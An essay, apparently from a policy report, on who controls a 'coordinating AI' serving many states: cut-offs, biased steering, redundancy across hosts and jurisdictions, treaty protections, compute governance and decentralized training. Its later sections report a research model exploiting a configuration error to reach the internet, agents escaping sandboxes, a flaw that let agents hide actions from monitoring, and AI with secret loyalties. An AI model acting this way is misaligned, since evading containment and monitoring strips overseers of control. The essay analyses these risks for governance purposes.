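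The wording still matters because it doesn't mention China. Brookings points out that it could cover any parallel effort, including one by American allies. A shared European, Japanese and Korean laboratory would duplicate some of what Pax Silica does, and the US government could decide that the laboratory's aims conflicted with its own. All three prospective partners have signed the declaration and need American chips, so they might drop the idea even if no letter were sent.

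A worldwide coordinating AI would have a worse problem than a regional laboratory, since it would need members from both groups. If the draft became policy and Washington counted a shared broker as a duplicative initiative, a country that joined the broker could lose its place in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan's membership in both groups shows that some governments would like to avoid choosing between the two, and they would be natural first customers for a neutral system.

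### Whom do these projects serve?

The EU's gigafactories are for users who live or work in the participating countries. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists the intended users as researchers, public bodies and businesses across Europe, especially small businesses. Noetra plans to share its models widely with developers and companies in Japan. Leicht's laboratory would serve its members' governments first and sell to the rest of the world later. Countries that contributed only money would get guaranteed access but not a full vote. Brookings similarly proposes giving members access in proportion to what they contribute. A poor country with no chips, money or factories to offer would have little claim to access under either proposal.

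Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation have wider memberships, but a treaty or declaration binds only the states that accept it. Twenty-nine founding members are 15% of the 193 states in the United Nations. Neither group could order non-members to follow an allocation of vaccine doses or fishing rights, and each would see an enforcer acting for the other as a hostile power.

An adviser needs only the consent of the parties to one negotiation and a computer to run on, not a mandate from the whole world. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, for example, already divides catches among its member states. It could commission a broker based on an open-weight model and, with its secretariat in Madrid, might qualify for time on a European public machine. Its members have accepted its authority over tuna, so the broker would start with the backing of a body the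 parties recognize, which none of the computing projects has. The members would still have to agree to let a machine in Spain read their negotiating positions.

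## What can operators and their governments do to a system that depends on them?

The operator of a coordinating AI can cut it off, ration it, raise its price, read the data it handles or change how it behaves. A government with authority over the operator can order any of these. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to disable its two best models for all customers worldwide for almost three weeks. Most public evidence concerns cut-offs like this one, and a system with hosts in several countries could survive many of them. Quiet changes to a system's behaviour would be harder to prevent, because few people would notice them.

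### Stopping and steering

An operator can cut off a system that uses its closed model or rented servers within minutes by disabling the customer's account. The contract limits when the operator may do this, but a customer who thinks the operator has broken it has to argue the point while the system is down. Long contracts can also end early. SpaceX's lease of chips to Reflection AI runs through 2029, but Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either company can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

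Rationing is milder. An operator can limit how many tokens a customer uses per minute, put its requests behind those of other customers, or withhold its newest models. A delay of a few seconds would hardly affect a broker that drafts treaties overnight. But if an allocator's agents bid against each other, delaying one state's agent could decide who wins.

How far an operator can raise its price depends on what it costs to leave. Suppose another host charges *p* per H100e-hour, moving costs *M* in total, and the system will need *N* more H100e-hours. The customer saves money by staying as long as the present host charges less than

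*p* + *M*/*N*

Running a million agents for governments and institutions takes 25,000 H100e, or 219 million H100e-hours a year. If moving them cost $50 million and other hosts charged $4.50 per H100e-hour, the present host could charge up to about $4.73, only 5% more, before moving became cheaper over a year. This assumes that another host has 25,000 H100e free. When chips are scarce, there may be no such host, and the present one can charge much more.

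Operators can also usually read a system's requests and answers, because chips usually work on unencrypted data. Some developers keep copies as well. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model, for the reasonable purpose of studying attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If forty states used Fable 5 as a broker, an American company would hold their confidential negotiating positions for a month. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant can demand data from American providers even when the providers store it abroad.

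The developer of a closed model can change its behaviour without retraining it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An operator can also send a request to a different model from the one the customer chose. The host of an open-weight model could alter the weights or add hidden instructions to each request.

A power to stop a system ends its service, while a power to steer it changes its results and leaves it running. Stopping is conspicuous and costs the operator revenue. Steering can go on for years. Suppose that disputes between two states should go each way half the time, but someone has altered the broker so that one state wins 52% of them. For the expected bias to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level, an auditor would need about

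(1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 2,400 decisions

and even then would detect it only about half the time. Most treaty bodies don't make that many decisions in decades. With open weights, a state could find the problem much faster by checking the broker's answers against its own copy.

An operator can also steer a system by threatening to shut it down. If forty governments rely on the system and the threat is credible, the operator can ask them for changes to the rules without ever having to carry out the threat.

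### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call states' use of such dependence "weaponized interdependence". In their 2019 article of that name, they argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions able to use that authority. The state can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

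One example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because of sanctions.

AI infrastructure has hubs of this kind too. American law applies to the five hyperscalers, to Nvidia and to the leading developers of closed models, so the US government could use them for both surveillance and cutting off access. But a coordinating AI would write proposals itself, whereas SWIFT passes on payment instructions that banks have written. Whoever controlled the AI could therefore also influence the terms of an agreement.

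In February 2026, the British MP Charlie Maynard asked Microsoft whether Britain should worry about the company's place in its government systems now that the United States had become a less reliable ally (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Hugh Milward, Microsoft's vice-president of corporate affairs in the UK, replied that "the infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels". He added that the US government has an interest in continuing to export digital services.

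A data centre that stays in place doesn't help a customer whose account no longer works. Milward's point about exports is stronger, because a government that cuts off foreign customers gives them a reason to buy elsewhere. But the risk of losing exports protects Britain better than it would protect a small international body, such as a commission that divides tuna catches, because no American company's exports depend on such a body.

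### Five cases

The table summarises five recent cases in which customers lost a service or came close to losing access to technology.

| Case | Date | Who acted | Legal basis | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Export-control directive | Almost three weeks | Anthropic restored access |
| International Criminal Court prosecutor's email | February–May 2025 | US president; Microsoft's role is in dispute | Sanctions order | No reported return to the account | The court reportedly chose other software |
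| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 28 August 2026 | OpenAI | Change-of-control clause in a contract | Existing models stayed available | New agreement on 2 December |
| Licences for advanced chips | January–May 2025 | US Commerce Department | Export-control rule | The rule never took effect | The department dropped it |
| Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain | From 1 March 2026 | Iran | None; military attack | More than six months | Permanent loss of some data |

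At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had released both models on Tuesday of that week, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included foreign nationals in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company did not try to separate customers by nationality, and calls the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

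The reasons for the order are unclear. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against use for hacking. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the department had lifted the controls without ever explaining them. Zafar also notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

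The order is worrying for a coordinating AI because its effects spread beyond the people it covered. It did not cover American citizens, but they lost access too. If a broker ran on a closed model and the developer's government barred one member state's citizens from using it, all forty states might lose their broker. A prepared system could have switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, which remained available, and continued at lower quality.

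Sanctions can have a similar effect without an order to the company. On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had earlier issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and his former defence minister, according to heise online's *Criminal Court*. Americans and American companies may not provide services to anyone under these sanctions and risk severe civil and criminal penalties if they do, according to Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025). A cautious company might therefore withdraw more services than the law requires.

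According to *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court. According to Techzine, Microsoft said it stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account. The AP report and Smith's denial could both be right about the basic facts, since the court could have kept its service while Khan lost his.

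Who made the decision is still in dispute. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft apologised to the British committee for an inaccuracy in its statements about the ICC, but still maintains that the court decided which users had access. In July 2025, the UK government cited Microsoft's denial when a member of parliament asked what would prevent foreign companies from unexpectedly withdrawing public-sector software, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The court seems to have been less reassured. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reports that the court decided to switch to openDesk, an open-source alternative, while Washington was reportedly considering sanctions on the whole institution.

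In the Cursor case, OpenAI threatened to withdraw service for its own reasons. Cursor is a programming tool that offers OpenAI's models alongside others, and SpaceX bought it in August 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It alleges that Twitter broke an earlier contract after Elon Musk bought it, and says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the maximum notice, 76 days, and said it would supply no new models during that period.

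OpenAI also had a commercial interest in leaving Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. It notes that developers could still have used supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, so the planned cut-off would have been only partial.

OpenAI never carried out its threat to cut off access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November, the day of the planned cut-off, and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how people may use the models and their output. The threat may have led to the new terms, but the companies may also have had other motives. Clubic relays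 unconfirmed suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI.

Chip licences work more slowly. A seller needs a licence before it ships controlled chips, and the US government can refuse the licence, delay it or attach conditions. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to the chips needed for training, including Nvidia's, and controlled exports of some closed models' weights. On 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The same day, it issued guidance that could create other licence requirements. Restrictions on sales to China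 continued.

The rule did not switch off any chips, but it complicated planning. Someone deciding in February 2025 where to build a data centre had to allow for country tiers that no longer applied in May. The United States could also use licences as a reward, such as for joining its Pax Silica group, though this is speculation.

The attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, required no legal authority over the operator. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that strikes on 1 March 2026 damaged two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. It cites the Uptime Institute, which describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that firefighting also caused water damage. Two months later, Khaleej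 Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 disrupted services in the UAE.

AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are supposed to keep a service running if one zone fails. The first attack took two of the three UAE zones offline, and further damage in April took down the whole Bahrain region. In September, AWS acknowledged that the Bahrain damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-availability zones services are designed to withstand" (quoted in The National, *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS could no longer recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers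 had already moved, many by restoring backups.

None of these cases involved someone secretly steering a model. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a slightly biased answer is much harder to notice than an email account that stops working.

### Five hosts, any two sufficient

Suppose a coordinating AI has five hosts, any two of which can carry the whole load. In a given year, each host has a 10% chance of withdrawing. If they decide independently, the system fails only when at least four of them withdraw. The probability is

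5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

or 0.046%, less than once in 2,000 years at a constant rate. Now suppose that all five are under one government, which has a 10% chance each year of ordering them all to stop. The probability of failure becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00046 ≈ 0.1004

or just over 10%. More companies would make almost no difference. Even if no company ever withdrew voluntarily, the probability would still be 10%.

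Spreading the hosts over several countries helps if the governments also act independently. In the table, each government has a 10% chance of stopping every host in its territory, and each host has a separate 10% chance of withdrawing. The percentages are invented for the example.

| Arrangement of the five hosts | Probability of failure in a year |
|---|---|
| All under one government | 10.04% |
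| Four under one government, one under another | 10.07% |
| Three under one government, two under another | 3.0% |
| Each under a different government | 0.55% |

Placing one host abroad doesn't help because the system needs two hosts to run. It slightly raises the probability of a shutdown, since a second government can now remove a host. Placing two hosts abroad cuts that probability by about two-thirds, and spreading hosts across five governments makes it 18 times lower than with one. Using different jurisdictions therefore matters more than using different companies, as long as the remaining hosts in other countries can run the system.

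Governments don't always act independently, though. Allies often impose sanctions together, and Opinio Juris warned that the ICC sanctions created risks for companies outside the United States too. If one government had a 5% chance of scaring all five hosts into dropping the system, the system would have at least a 5% chance of failing, wherever the hosts were.

A system is safest when its data centres are spread across different governments, companies and regions. The UAE and Bahrain have different governments, but Iran attacked data centres in both. A single war would be unlikely to reach five Amazon data centres on five continents, but they would share an owner and much of their software. The National cites the global Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 as an example of the damage this can cause.

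It is also expensive. If any two hosts must be able to carry the load, each needs half the full capacity, so five hosts together need two and a half times the full capacity. For a million institutional agents, that means reserving 62,500 H100e instead of 25,000. At $4.50 an hour each, the annual cost rises from about $1 billion to $2.5 billion. The hosts could sell the spare capacity in quiet times, but they would have to reclaim it during a crisis, when other customers might need it too.

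More hosts also mean more opportunities to spy. If every host can read all the data and each has a 10% chance of leaking it or handing it to a government, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

compared with 10% for one host. For tampering, the effect goes the other way. With five hosts, the parties can send the same question to all of them and investigate any answer that differs. Honest hosts may also differ slightly, because different chips round numbers differently, so small discrepancies wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated.

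### Copies, escrow and encryption

A spare host is useful only if the system can move to it. Software is portable if it avoids features that only one cloud offers, but the project also has to keep current copies of its data elsewhere. If it copies the data once an hour, it can lose up to an hour's work. The AWS customers whose only copy was in Bahrain lost everything stored there, even if their software was portable.

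Changing the model is more delicate than changing the host, because two models may produce different compromises from the same facts, and a state that gains from the change may be accused of having arranged it. The parties would do well to agree on a fallback model in advance and test it on old cases. National Law Review recommends that companies list every internal tool that calls a model such as Fable 5. They should also check aliases and fallback settings, since a tool can switch models without its users realising.

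If the project uses a closed model, it could ask the developer to place a copy of the weights in escrow with a trusted third party, who would release it if the developer stopped providing the service. Software companies already make such arrangements for source code. But another organization would then hold the developer's most valuable asset, and would have to protect it from theft and espionage for years.

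Escrow also has a legal weakness. An escrow agent in the United States would have to obey the same order as the developer. An agent abroad would need to receive the weights before the order came, and the transfer might require a licence, as it would have for some models under the AI Diffusion Rule. With open weights, the project can keep its own copies in several countries, which is another reason to prefer them.

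Spare hosts and escrow don't prevent spying, but a technique called confidential computing can help. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, can keep data encrypted against the machine's owner while they process it. They can also produce a signed report of the software they are running. Each state could check that report before sending its negotiating position, which would make it harder for the host to read the data or change the model. The host could still switch the machine off, and the states would have to trust the chipmaker's keys and design.

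### Outlasting a chip embargo

A refusal of chip licences affects future deliveries, so an existing system has time to adapt. Suppose that a project with 25,000 H100e can't buy any more, and that a sixth of the original chips wear out each year, in line with a six-year useful life. After two years it has about 16,700. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the same service then needs only

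25,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 2,800 H100e

An embargo would be a nuisance for an adviser with a fixed task. The project could keep 10–20% extra chips for early failures and wouldn't need a large stockpile. It would also need spare memory and networking equipment, and people who can repair the machines, since an embargo could cover all of these.

An enforcer that had to match the frontier would run short of chips much sooner, since at recent growth rates it would need 16 times as many after two years. Buying them in advance would cost far more than most governments could justify, and newer designs would make many of them obsolete before anyone used them.

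### Duties to serve

Railways and telephone companies have often had a legal duty to serve every customer on similar terms. A similar duty for cloud companies and model developers would bar them from refusing a customer because it competes with them, or charging it an unreasonable price. A coordinating AI would then be less exposed to commercial disputes.

The duty would need exceptions for customers who break the rules, and an operator could use those exceptions as a pretext. OpenAI, for instance, cited past breaches of its terms, not competition, to justify its notice to Cursor. A court or regulator would have to decide whether the reason was genuine, which could take longer than the notice period. The law could require the operator to continue service in the meantime, but the operator might then have to keep serving a customer who really was using a model to attack computer networks.

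A duty to serve also wouldn't protect customers from the government that imposed it. Congress could require Anthropic to serve every lawful customer, but an export-control directive would make some of those customers unlawful. The duty would be most useful against private companies, which seem to be the smaller danger if governments can stop several hosts at once.

### Treaty immunity

States could sign a treaty that protects the system from their own orders. International organisations already have such agreements, in which host countries promise not to search their offices or seize their archives. Estonia stores copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives its servers protection similar to an embassy's.

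The ICC has such protection in the Netherlands, where it is based, but this did not help Khan. The sanctions came from the United States, which is not a member of the court, and they bound an American supplier. A treaty protecting a coordinating AI would have to bind the governments of the AI's suppliers as well as its host government. The governments with the most power over chips and cloud services would give up the most by signing.

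They might still sign if the system were useful enough to them, or if other signatories controlled something they needed. They would probably insist on exceptions for national security, and the June directive to Anthropic cited national security authorities. The treaty could limit these exceptions by requiring written reasons, a notice period and review by a panel from several countries. A government could still ignore the treaty, but a 90-day notice period would give the parties time to move their data to another host.

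Even a narrow treaty would help a body such as the tuna commission in Madrid. Spain could promise not to read or interrupt a broker running on a Spanish machine, but if an American company maintained that machine, the commission would need the same promise from the United States.

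## Who would hold power over such a system?

Running a coordinating AI outside the large operators' machines removes their power over it, but somebody still has to be able to correct it when it goes wrong. Having only a few operators makes correction easier in principle, because a government knows which companies to contact. In practice, when OpenAI halted its most advanced training in September 2026, the company itself decided when to stop and when to restart. Whoever controls a coordinator that many states rely on also gains power, even if no hyperscaler is involved. Competing systems can limit that power if the coordinator only gives advice, but nobody has a convincing way to limit it if the coordinator also enforces decisions.

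### Coups with fewer people

Anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has usually needed many helpers. Soldiers have to follow the orders and officials have to carry out the new policies, and any of them may refuse. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and the staff of AI companies.
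2. Leaders can make these systems obey them personally, whereas human staff have loyalties of their own.
3. Someone with access to a system's training can give it a secret loyalty, which others may not detect and which it could pass on to the AI systems it helps to build.
4. The few people who control the most capable systems can use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design before anyone else has anything comparable.
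5. A small group, such as the leaders of an AI company or a government, can therefore take power without the cooperation that earlier coups needed.

The argument depends heavily on how soon AI can replace soldiers and officials. But an operator that hosts a global coordinator could do a lot of damage without replacing any of them. A coordinator with a secret loyalty could tilt many agreements slightly in one direction, and an auditor might need to examine thousands of decisions to notice.

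The plotters would be taking a risk too. Using AI in place of people who might object would mean removing many of the people who could check what the AI was doing. If the AI had goals of its own, it would then be much freer to pursue them.

### Losing influence without a coup

Nobody has to plot anything in the scenario that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

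1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them on course by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
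5. Problems in one system spread to the others, for example when a company uses its profits to shape the law.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens.

Governments that rely on oil revenue offer some evidence for the third claim. They depend less on taxing citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might treat its citizens similarly.

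A coordinating AI would fit this pattern well. Ministers would still sign the treaties, but the system would draft them, explain them, and perhaps advise each minister on whether to sign. Kulveit and colleagues similarly describe politicians who formally make the decisions while AI tells them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. The objection is fair to the argument as a whole, because if AI stopped improving while it still needed people for most work, people would keep much of their leverage. Such a halt is less reassuring about a coordinator, because states can come to depend on a system that never improves, just as banks depend on SWIFT, which only passes on messages.

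### Who can restrain an operator?

Large operators answer to other people. Governments can give them orders, customers can leave for rivals, and staff can refuse instructions or talk to journalists. These constraints make an open seizure of power by a cloud company look unlikely today, but they work better against some kinds of abuse than others.

Staff are the best protection against a secret loyalty, since someone has to put it there and colleagues may notice. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect this protection to weaken as companies hand more of their research and security to AI. Customers are good at resisting higher prices, but they can't punish a bias they haven't noticed. Rivals have a motive to expose one another, although several also invest in one another or rent one another's chips.

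A government can restrain an operator more forcefully than any of these can, unless the government itself is abusing the system. If forty states shared a broker, the US government's power to command the broker's host would do little to reassure them.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a more general objection to relying on checks and balances. One institution's influence over another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Using a healthy institution to restrain an unhealthy one can also move the problem from one to the other. If states tax AI companies and support citizens with the money, citizens depend on the state instead of the companies. Similarly, a government that took over a coordinating AI to protect it from its operator would acquire the operator's powers.

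### Counting chips

Concentration has advantages for regulators. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects. Inspectors can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Officials can also measure how much compute someone has. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and sellers can refuse to supply a buyer.

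A government could use these properties to find out who is training large models, steer chips towards useful projects, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies, and controls that would require several parties to approve a risky training run. They don't all support every proposal, and they warn that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They suggest safeguards such as exempting small amounts of compute and giving those affected procedural protections. Controls that let a government deny chips to a reckless laboratory would also let it block a coordinating AI it dislikes.

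Two years later, counting chips works well for owners who don't hide them. It works less well for the others. Estimates of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e. A run of Grok 4's size takes about 96,000 H100e for 100 days, so the uncertainty alone is

(1,600,000 − 300,000) ÷ 96,000 ≈ 13 such runs at the same time

Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes even one such run difficult. A single site with 96,000 H100e would also need roughly 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from its electricity supplier.

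Training across several sites makes detection harder, but perhaps not by much. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about this overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work across many sites. Anyone secretly building smaller sites would still need large amounts of fibre to connect them. However, Transformer adds that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips, so it could reduce the need for both large sites and fibre.

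Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, worry more about developers who divide a training run to stay below a legal limit. Suppose cloud companies must report any job above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who wants to use 5 × 10²⁵ could rent a set of chips from each of ten companies, run a job of 5 × 10²⁴ on each set, and combine the results as training proceeds. No company would have to report its job. The sets of chips would have to exchange data, but seldom enough to make the pattern hard to spot. Participants in the INTELLECT-1 run synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The cloud companies could catch the developer by comparing records, but they have little reason to do so unless a law requires it.

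### Eleven days in September

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

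A pause like this can be expensive. If half of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 had stood idle for 11 days, the lost time would have been worth about $1 billion at Google's rental rate of $4.50 an hour per chip. OpenAI probably found other work for many of them, but it still held back its most valuable research while its competitors could continue.

The episode is weak evidence for governing through compute, however. OpenAI found the problem, chose the remedy and decided when it was good enough. No inspector had to detect the training run, and no supplier withheld chips. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

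A day earlier, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review brought outsiders into the company, which is an improvement on self-assessment, but it did not give them a veto.

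The June directive to Anthropic is better evidence that a few operators are easy to restrain, since one order to one company was enough. But the US government controlled access to the models rather than the chips, and a concentrated industry is also easy to command for bad reasons.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, relies on promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

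- controls inside the company, including monitoring of models for dangerous abilities and for breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It doesn't name a common auditor or a single way to test models, so two companies could pass quite different tests. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

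The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own many of the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, are not among them. The controls are also designed to address models that hack or help someone make weapons, so an operator could follow all of them and still bias a broker that it hosted for forty states.

Having few operators helps those with legal power over them, mainly the US government, if they choose to use it. Everyone else has to rely on the operators' goodwill. The operators showed considerable goodwill in September, but no other state could have forced them to cooperate.

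### No off switch

No one can seize control of a system by capturing its central operator if it doesn't have one, but there may also be no one who can stop it. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, considers being unable to stop such a system the most serious long-term risk of training models collectively. Long works at Pluralis Research, the company behind the Pluralis-8B run, so he is describing a danger in his own company's project.

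In "protocol learning", people contribute compute to train a model and receive partial ownership in return. The finished model stays divided among their machines, and using it requires credentials that the owners hold and can transfer. No participant or group should be able to assemble the full weights for less than it would cost to train the model again. Otherwise someone could copy the model into an ordinary data centre, sell access more cheaply, and leave the contributors with nothing.

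An operator can shut down its own data centre. In Long's network, the model keeps running as long as enough machines remain online to hold all its parts. Suppose that 1,000 machines each hold one of 50 parts, so every part has 20 copies. The model stops if all 20 copies of any part disappear. If each owner independently leaves with probability *p*, the probability that the model stops is

1 − (1 − *p*²⁰)⁵⁰

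| Chance that each owner leaves | Chance that the model stops |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

Half the owners could therefore leave in alarm with almost no effect. The real situation could be worse, because the remaining machines could copy a part that was becoming scarce. Owners would also lose income by leaving, and the more useful the model was, the more they would lose. Long adds that a persuasive model might recruit new participants to replace them.

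A deliberate attack would need to disable far fewer machines. In this example, authorities could stop the model by seizing all 20 copies of one part, or 2% of the network, if they knew where those copies were. They would have to act quickly, and the owners would have good reason to hide which machines held what. If the authorities succeeded, nobody could easily restore the model, because nobody would have the full weights. An ordinary open-weight model is harder to destroy, since one saved copy is enough to restart it.

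Long suggests that, in an emergency, a government could also sabotage training. Some networks would check only a sample of participants' work and confiscate a deposit from anyone they caught cheating. A government willing to lose many deposits could keep rejoining and sending bad updates until training failed. This would not affect a coordinator already in service unless it kept learning from new updates.

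Kryś and colleagues agree that a fully decentralised network could leave no obvious place to intervene. They say this differs from releasing open weights, because although governments can't recall the weights, running them at scale still requires specialised chips, usually in large data centres. No training network was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025. The 2026 Pluralis run still depended on the company's own machines, so Pluralis could have ended it at any time.

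For now, the No-Off Problem matters less to a coordinating AI than it might seem. A million agents for governments and institutions need about 25,000 H100e, and it makes sense to run them in a few data centres with known owners. The problem would become serious if the designers scattered the system over thousands of anonymous machines to protect it from every government.

### Does openness make up for it?

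Despite the No-Off Problem, Long thinks protocol learning would make AI safer overall. He expects companies to race less, because pooled compute could exceed what any one company has, and cooperation would then produce the best model. The model's design and training data would be public, which he says would remove the risk of hidden flaws. Nobody could extract the weights to quietly remove the safeguards.

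The argument about racing holds only if the network is bigger than any company's fleet. Long points out that Bitcoin's machines drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. A year after that, OpenAI alone was drawing 1.9 gigawatts, about a ninth of Bitcoin's 2022 figure. No pooled AI network has come near 17 gigawatts or even 1.9, and as long as pooled models trail the frontier, the companies have no reason to stop racing.

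Pooled ownership also wouldn't keep large operators out. Long proposes to allocate ownership by the compute each participant contributes, and accepts that big data centres could join. If the other participants brought 25,000 H100e, far more than any network has assembled so far, Google could get a majority by contributing slightly more than that, or about 0.5% of the compute it owned at the end of 2025. A network of states might do better to give each member one vote, but it would then need another way to reward members for supplying machines.

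If the training data were public, a state that suspected a broker of favouring someone could examine what the developers had taught it, which most open-weight releases don't allow. But Long goes too far when he says that this removes the whole category of risk. Participants can send harmful updates as well as bad data, and he acknowledges that nobody had an effective way to prove that each participant in training a frontier model had done the right calculation.

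His solution to tampering also creates a problem. If nobody can extract the weights, states can't check a broker's answers against their own copies or take the model with them if they leave the network. I would prefer ordinary open weights for a coordinator, even though people can misuse them, because the members need independent checks more than they need to sell access.

Kryś and colleagues don't take a side on whether decentralised AI is good overall. They recommend asking how much it adds to existing risks, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays far behind the frontier and defences improve. They also see a benefit that would suit a coordinator, which is that participants can train a model on private data without sharing the data. Member states of a tuna commission, for instance, could improve a shared model with their detailed catch records without handing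 the records over. The model might still reveal something about the records, so the states would need additional privacy protections.

### Who should hold the switch?

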